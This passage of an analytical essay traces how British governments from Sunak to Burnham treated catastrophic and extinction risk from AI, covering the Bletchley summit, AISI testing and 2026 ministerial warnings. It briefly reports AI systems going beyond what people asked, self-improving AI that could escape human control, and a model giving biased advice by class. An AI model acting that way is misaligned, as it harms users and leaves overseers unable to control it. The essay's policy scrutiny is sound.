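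Sunak could reply that the sensible response to uncertainty is to learn more, and that AISI was there to do it. Gill defended him this way, writing that a government should understand the facts before "jumping to solutions" and that waiting kept policy agile. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which might be obsolete within a year, but a poor one against making companies disclose what they are doing, because a disclosure law is itself a way to learn. The Government Office for Science had just listed compulsory reporting of large training runs and compulsory safety assessments among its options. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that made reporting mandatory for some models, even though American officials did not fully understand the technology. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in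 *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the point on 8 November, when it questioned Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department (transcript in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The King's Speech the day before had contained no AI bill, although the committee had recommended a narrow one. Mian said that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Greg Clark, the chair, answered that it would be a "bizarre remarkable coincidence" if AI had changed so fast and not one regulator's powers needed adjusting. He asked whether the Electoral Commission could deal with deepfakes, and Mian did not know. Clark said that Parliament's next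 chance to legislate would be in 2025.

Mian relied on AISI for the most capable models, and AISI could access them only with the companies' consent. Clifford said the companies had entered the agreement in good faith, but it was not a law, and "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

### What the countries signed

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. ITPro Today traced it to the panic that followed the CAIS statement. Tudorache believed that Sunak had begun to sound the alarm in earnest only after the March open letter calling for a pause. Clifford gave MPs a third explanation that mentioned neither text. He said that the model behind ChatGPT's paid version had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that in 2024 companies would release models with 10 to 100 times that investment, whose abilities nobody could predict. Sunak, he said, wanted governments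 to meet before then. Clifford's account shows that No 10 had another possible reason for holding the summit, but it does not rule out the statement as a cause, since he had worked on the summit for only about ten weeks and was defending its design.

On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The key sentence refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, but the declaration does not define which harms would be catastrophic. Just before that sentence, the countries express special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and mention "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".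 Clifford told MPs that the catastrophic risks in the declaration included AI helping a terrorist to build a bioweapon. This is a reasonable reading of the reference to biotechnology, but it is more specific than the text.

The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The countries accepted that AI could do catastrophic harm and that people might fail to control it, but did not say that it could end humanity. Sunak had quoted a stronger claim in his speech six days earlier. Clifford said that the hosts had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level", and it would have been hard to get so many governments to agree on extinction when their own experts did not. The declaration also mentions "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, terms used in the British white paper, but leaves countries free to differ.

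According to the summit's readout, which Frank quotes, the delegates thought that current systems are "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk". This is compatible with Sunak's speech, since he was talking about future systems.

Two further agreements added practical steps to the declaration. Ministers commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio, which would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. This was the nearest thing to the expert panel that Sunak had proposed. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, backed government safety testing. Clifford said this meant testing the next models for the most extreme risks before their release. China was not in this group, but Clifford denied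 that there had been a disagreement. He said such intrusive testing was only ever going to involve countries with close security ties.

### Doom and the guest list

Gill reported that critics had complained before the summit of "a narrow cast list" and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical risks. Most of the civil society groups that were in London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and met at the British Library instead. Frank wrote that many civil rights, labour and other campaigners saw the narrow agenda as a corporate takeover of AI safety.

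The American government made a similar case more politely. In a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave the example of an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" ITPro Today reported "diverging priorities" between No 10 and the White House, whose executive order covered bias and lost jobs as well as national security. It also reported, citing one unnamed source, that Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders invited.

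Harris was using "existential" in a different sense from Sunak's. Her example is relevant to what governments should spend their time on, but not to whether AI could cause extinction. Before the summit opened, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, had explained that Sunak chose to focus it on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. That is a fair defence of the summit's focus but a weaker one of Sunak's overall policy, because at home he was leaving bias and similar harms to existing regulators under voluntary principles.

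Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, arguing that much more powerful models were a year away, and Mian called the supposed split between the two camps "massively oversold". They said bias had been on the agenda. AISI researchers had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. But Clifford conceded that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk" and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues.

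He said that the British and American governments had been in daily contact before the summit and that the executive order used a very similar list of safety risks. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had given British leadership "a full-throated endorsement" on stage. Both accounts can be true, because the Americans agreed with the British about dangerous models but also wanted to talk about many other issues.

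Clifford also denied that the companies had captured the process. He argued that a firm building something unusually powerful should "face unusual scrutiny", and that the burden of testing fell on a few very large corporations, not on small ones. This addresses the fear that big companies wanted rules to keep out rivals, but not the complaint that they had avoided binding rules altogether.

After the summit, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the package was near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier, and that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". He was less impressed by the prime minister's "oddly deferential" public interview with Elon Musk on the second evening. He also doubted that Britain could keep its lead, because most of the leading companies were American, other countries would host the next summits, and the voluntary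 arrangements agreed at Bletchley could soon become legal requirements in the United States and Europe.

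## Later accounts and later governments, 2024 to December 2026

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election, and some people who dealt with his government have since described how No 10 came to worry about AI. In *The silent coup*, an investigation for the New Statesman, Dunn (2026) traces that worry largely to private briefings from scientists and AI companies.

### Who had warned No 10

Henry de Zoete, who had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. According to Dunn, de Zoete told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risk the models might pose. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing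 deepfake of his own voice. Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

The date of the British briefing is uncertain. The best-known White House meeting with AI executives took place on 4 May 2023. If de Zoete meant that meeting, the British briefing may have been the Downing Street meeting of 24 May. But Dunn's order of events suggests that he went to Case soon after arriving. If so, the companies' warning would have reached No 10 months before CAIS published its statement. Sunak has said that he met Anthropic's chief executive only at the May roundtable, apart from any contact at large events, so any earlier briefing from Anthropic probably went to officials.

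Dunn gives no month for the Hassabis briefing either. If it came before 30 May, Sunak had already heard the argument from a signatory when CAIS published the statement. If it came afterwards, the statement may have prompted him to ask for it.

Geoffrey Hinton also visited Downing Street, where he told Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, that superintelligence carried huge risks. A former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario", in which rogue chatbots launch nuclear weapons. Hinton thought that was a risk too, but he was more concerned about persuasion. He reportedly said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence could get people to do. Dunn places the visit shortly after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. But Hinton did not leave Google and begin his public warnings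 until May 2023, when he also met science ministers, so the visit may have happened that month.

Dunn has other explanations for Sunak's interest. Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley and understood the technology better than most of Westminster. Britain also had no leading general-purpose model of its own, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Dunn thinks this left Sunak no choice but to seek a role for Britain as a convener. That would explain why he held a summit even if he had no fear of extinction, but not why he chose a subject that some in the industry disliked. One former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, protesting, "You're putting people off AI".

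Most of Dunn's interviewees spoke anonymously, and former officials have some reason to remember seeing the danger early. Dunn's larger argument is that AI companies have gained too much influence over the British state, so he would be likely to emphasise their visits. Other insiders described 2023 differently. The two people who described the 24 May meeting to Time gave a larger role to what was almost certainly the CAIS statement. When Matt Clifford explained the summit to MPs in November 2023, he talked about the rising cost and unpredictable abilities of new models.

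These accounts are hard to separate because the same people appear in several of them. Altman, Hassabis and Hinton all signed the CAIS statement and had private access to the government. Hassabis's signature was not really a second source for a prime minister who had already heard from him in person.

### Sunak at Anthropic

Sunak now gives his recollections as a paid adviser to one of those companies, Anthropic. In 2025 he asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), the watchdog that vetted jobs taken by former ministers, about becoming a part-time senior adviser there. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that he would give the company's leaders his view of economic and geopolitical trends, a role he compared to an internal think tank. He would donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up.

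The committee's conditions barred Sunak from using privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby or approach the government on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on bids for government work. He also had to avoid matters where his policymaking as prime minister would create a conflict. The two-year limits ended in July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date.

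ACOBA did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak had taken no decisions specific to Anthropic, and by his account the company approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. But the committee called him "the driving force behind" the Bletchley summit and noted that his policies could be seen as beneficial to a company like Anthropic.

This affects how much weight to give to what Sunak now says about the period, but not the evidence from 2023, which was already on the record. Giving away the salary removes most of his financial motive, but he still has a professional tie to a firm whose chief executive signed the statement, and some reason to remember the companies' warnings as sincere and well founded.

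### Growth first

Hassabis returned to Downing Street in November 2024 to address Keir Starmer's Labour cabinet. He had discussed an existential threat with Sunak, but Dunn reports that he described AI to Starmer's ministers as a solution that could bring economic growth and take administrative work off the civil service. Starmer told them he thought they should be optimistic. Case, who was in the room, said that after a hard start in office the ministers were thinking, "This is the way out of this problem."

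Hassabis may not have changed his mind, since he had also talked about scientific breakthroughs in 2023, but his audience now had different needs. Labour was short of money, and the Tony Blair Institute had estimated that year that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. By March 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was saying that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other major economy. She called it "the defining technology of our era". Sunak had described it in much the same way in May 2023, before going on to talk about guardrails.

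Labour kept AISI, but in February 2025 it changed the "Safety" in the name to "Security". The government headed its announcement "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change", the last three words being Starmer's slogan. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, a transcript from February 2026, lists Kanishka Narayan, the minister who later talked about extinction, as "Minister for AI Opportunities". These titles and headlines suggest that the Starmer government mostly wanted people to hear about growth, though they are weak evidence of what ministers believed.

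Parliamentarians continued to invoke the CAIS sentence through a statement organised by ControlAI, a campaign group. Signatories noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and asked the government to keep Labour's promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. More than 100 MPs and peers had signed by December 2025. The statement did not commit ministers to anything, but it linked the warning to a demand for legislation, which CAIS had deliberately left out of its own statement.

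### Burnham and the AISI letter

Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer by September 2026, was cautious at first. That month Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI ending the human species within ten years at more than 10%. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised that report in the Commons, Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security" and added that it might also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The same month, he told the United Nations that the leading laboratories were a "multiplier of risk".

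On 30 November Burnham went much further when he spoke to the Liaison Committee, the committee of senior MPs that had asked Sunak about the dangers of AI in July 2023. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says that AI is advancing towards "systems that could build themselves without human control" and that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point", beyond which AI could improve itself "in ways that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control". He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and promised to put this at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

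His main evidence was a briefing from AISI. Its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, and the institute published it the next day at Burnham's request. A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarises its contents, which come from the institute's own safety tests and from the laboratories' internal data:

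- OpenAI reported that for each day a researcher worked, AI agents did nearly six eight-hour days of work under that researcher's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year.
- Anthropic reported that AI models were leading 26% of its research and development, with people only supervising, compared with less than 1% in February.
- METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before as a result.

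The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which came out on the same day, explains why this could weaken human control. More capable AI can do more research, which produces more capable AI. Progress could then outrun people's ability to measure what the models can do and to test safety measures. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation also does more to shape the next, and people might eventually have little or no part in it. The institute said that it did not know how far or how fast this would go, and that progress might also slow down. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

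Burnham's claim was in some ways stronger than any Sunak made. Sunak had called losing control of AI unlikely, whereas Burnham said in his own voice that the tipping point was already approaching. But the official account of Burnham's remarks does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and he did not say what might happen to people after they lost control. He did describe how they might lose it, while Sunak had quoted a sentence about extinction and said little about how AI might cause it.

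Sunak had based his case on outside experts, many of whom ran or worked for AI companies. Burnham, a prime minister from another party, could cite the public body that was briefing him. Sunak had founded it, and it had three years' experience of testing models and no product to sell.

Some of Burnham's sources were the same as Sunak's, though. Burnham had also spoken to Dario Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday before the hearing, and planned to speak to Altman in the following days. All three had met Sunak on 24 May 2023. The figures on automated research came from the companies, since an outside body cannot easily count what happens inside a laboratory, and the dispute over Anthropic's model had shown that AISI's access still depended on goodwill, as Clifford had admitted to MPs in 2023. De Zoete, who had arranged for the companies to brief Sunak's government, signed the letter to Burnham.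 His involvement is no reason to distrust the letter, but it makes Burnham's advice less independent of Sunak's than the change from a petition to an official briefing would suggest.

Burnham was also concerned about a cyberattack that had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He also had less support from the United States than Sunak had. The Biden administration had backed the Bletchley summit, but Trump had called talk of AI risk a hoax, and his White House had reportedly told G20 members to avoid new global rules.

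### Narayan and extinction

Narayan was the one who spoke about extinction. At Labour's annual conference in late September, Fortune asked him about the claim by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan replied that when people in the laboratories said they were very worried, "you have to take that seriously" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Sunak had made the same argument in Washington in June 2023, when he cited "the creators themselves".

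Narayan then explained why he was not especially worried himself. He was "much more focused" on cyberattacks and the spread of tools that raised biological and chemical risks. He was also concerned about models that went beyond what people had asked them to do, but he said the logical steps from that to an existential question were "quite significant and severe". Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that, a few days later, he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle way between that and "boomerism".

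By 2 December Narayan sounded quite different. Lynch (2026), in the Press Association report *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, wrote that he had "suggested" he was worried about the possibility. Powell (2026), in *Ai Apocalypse*, quoted him as "incredibly worried" and said he was speaking on Times Radio, but this quotation is second-hand because Powell was retelling a newspaper column by Emma Brockes. The word "suggested" also leaves it unclear whether Narayan raised extinction himself or agreed with an interviewer who had.

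Even on the weaker reading, a minister who attended cabinet had said that the possibility of human extinction worried him. Sunak never said that about himself in 2023, though he did call the prospect concerning. Narayan could consistently think that a disaster needs many unlikely steps and still worry about it, but "incredibly worried" is an odd phrase from someone who had been complaining about doomerism nine weeks earlier. The obvious explanation is the AISI letter and Burnham's warning, which came two days before the Press Association's report.
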